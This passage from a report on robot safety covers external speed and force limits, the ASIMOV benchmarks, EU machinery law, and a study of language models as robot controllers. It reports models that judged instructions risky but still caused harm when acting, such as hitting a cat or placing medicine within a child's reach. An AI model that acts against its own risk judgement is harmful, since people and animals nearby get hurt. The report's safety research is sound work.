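*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) supports this division of labour. It tested four language models as controllers for a humanoid robot in 40 sessions. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently responded in proportion to the situation, for instance by slowing down instead of stopping or carrying on. The study recommends enforcing clear rules, such as speed limits, outside the model. It leaves context-dependent rules, such as not handing someone a tool blade first, to future research.

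The bag shows how much external limits can do. Suppose the robot shakes it smoothly, moving up to a distance A either side of the centre with a top speed v. The peak acceleration is

$$a = v^2 / A$$

A 5 cm shake repeated four times a second reaches about 1.3 metres per second and an acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times that of gravity. If the controller caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second, a 5 cm shake can reach only 5 m/s², about half of gravity's acceleration. A 1 cm shake at the same top speed still reaches 25 m/s², so the controller also needs to limit acceleration or force. With both limits, it can prevent a violent shake.

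A controller that limits force can't prevent a robot from gently shaking something fragile. Accelerating a 300-gram jar at 5 m/s² takes only 1.5 newtons, far below the 200-newton ceiling that Fan and colleagues based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for contact between robots and people. The jar may still crack if it knocks against another jar in the bag, and the controller can't distinguish it from a plush toy of the same weight. If engineers lowered the limits until no jar could break, the robot might no longer be able to free a stuck toy. They could set lower limits just for glassware, but someone or something would have to recognize the glass first.

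Workspace limits involve a similar compromise. A boundary around the conveyor belt keeps the shaking away from a worker standing next to the belt. But if engineers draw the boundary tightly around the normal packing movements, the second arm can't reach the bag to help.

### Tests of whether a model recognizes harm

Recognizing the glass takes some knowledge of what can go wrong. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test AI models on this knowledge. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on injuries reported by hospitals, and two leading models of the time scored about 90% on those questions.

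*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which added tests of whether models detect danger developing in a video and stay within a particular robot's physical limits. Physical safety includes facts such as that a box may be too heavy to lift and that nobody should hand a child hot coffee. The models assessed risk better in text than in video and had trouble with the limits of specific robots. Smaller models, which are easier to run on board a robot, generally did worse.

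The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 models. It measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests that trigger an action), can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), which gives no scores. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes the benchmark as necessary but notes that it doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

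Google's design includes a reasoning model that can plan in words and a separate model that moves the robot, so a sound plan from the reasoning model can restrain the robot's movements. GEN-1 has no separate planner that could refuse, and it outputs movements, so it can't answer a written question about whether to shake a bag of jars.

Even when a model can judge whether an instruction is risky, its judgment may not predict what it does. Chang and colleagues asked twelve general-purpose models whether carrying out each instruction would be risky, and ten judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra recognized that closing the microwave near the cat was risky. It then planned to keep clear of the cat, but hit the cat when closing the door.

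Across all twelve models, 37.4% of attempts ended in harm. In about half of those, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Having the models write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm to 30.4%, which suggests they often had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it.

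Chang and colleagues also tested eight policies that output only movements. Because these policies can't refuse in words, the researchers counted staying still as refusing. Seven of the eight never stayed still in a hazardous scene. The eighth, the original OpenVLA, did so in 4.4% of attempts, but it also failed every harmless task in the test, so it may have been unable to act.

The general-purpose models did worst with poisoning hazards, such as putting medicine within a child's reach, where they created a dangerous arrangement in 61.1% of attempts. Gently shaking a glass jar is similar because that movement also looks harmless. The simulator checks only for dangerous arrangements, not injuries, so the percentages don't predict accident rates.

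Generalist could run a comparable test without asking GEN-1 any questions. Staff would snag a plush toy in one bag and an imitation glass jar in another, and record how the robot handled each. The test needs both objects because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score with the jar alone.

### Robot standards and European law

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including its surroundings. The standard is better suited to external limits, such as a protective stop, than to teaching a policy to tell glass from plush.

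Safety functions must also be extremely reliable. Jindal and colleagues hope that better AI models will eventually meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by performance level. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that folds 300 boxes an hour with a 99% success rate fails three times an hour. Few of those failures would endanger anyone, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable, but a high success rate is little evidence that a model can serve as a safety function. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind cautions that its models' ability to stop when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

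The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of higher-risk machinery that require assessment by an outside body. One category is safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. A policy such as GEN-1 doesn't seem to perform a safety function if it only packs toys, however much it improvises, although the machine still has to meet the regulation's general safety requirements. If the manufacturer also relied on the policy to stop the arm when a person came near, it probably would.

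The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. Intertek says the regulation's meaning is much broader than many technologists might assume. Even on a narrow reading, which covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, GEN-1.5 would be hard to classify, because a new demonstration in its input changes its behaviour without changing its parameters.

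For machinery that counts as self-evolving, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers must ensure that safety-relevant decisions are logged and that people can still intervene. The regulation's category of "substantial modification" also includes unforeseen digital changes that create a new hazard and require extra guards. A customer who fine-tuned a toy-packing robot to pack knives could be making such a modification.

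More detailed rules on AI will come later. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, up to a year and a half after the regulation starts to apply. In the meantime, manufacturers may use relevant standards developed for the AI Act.

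These rules mainly protect people and cover property only "where appropriate", so a robot might comply with all of them and still crack a customer's jars.
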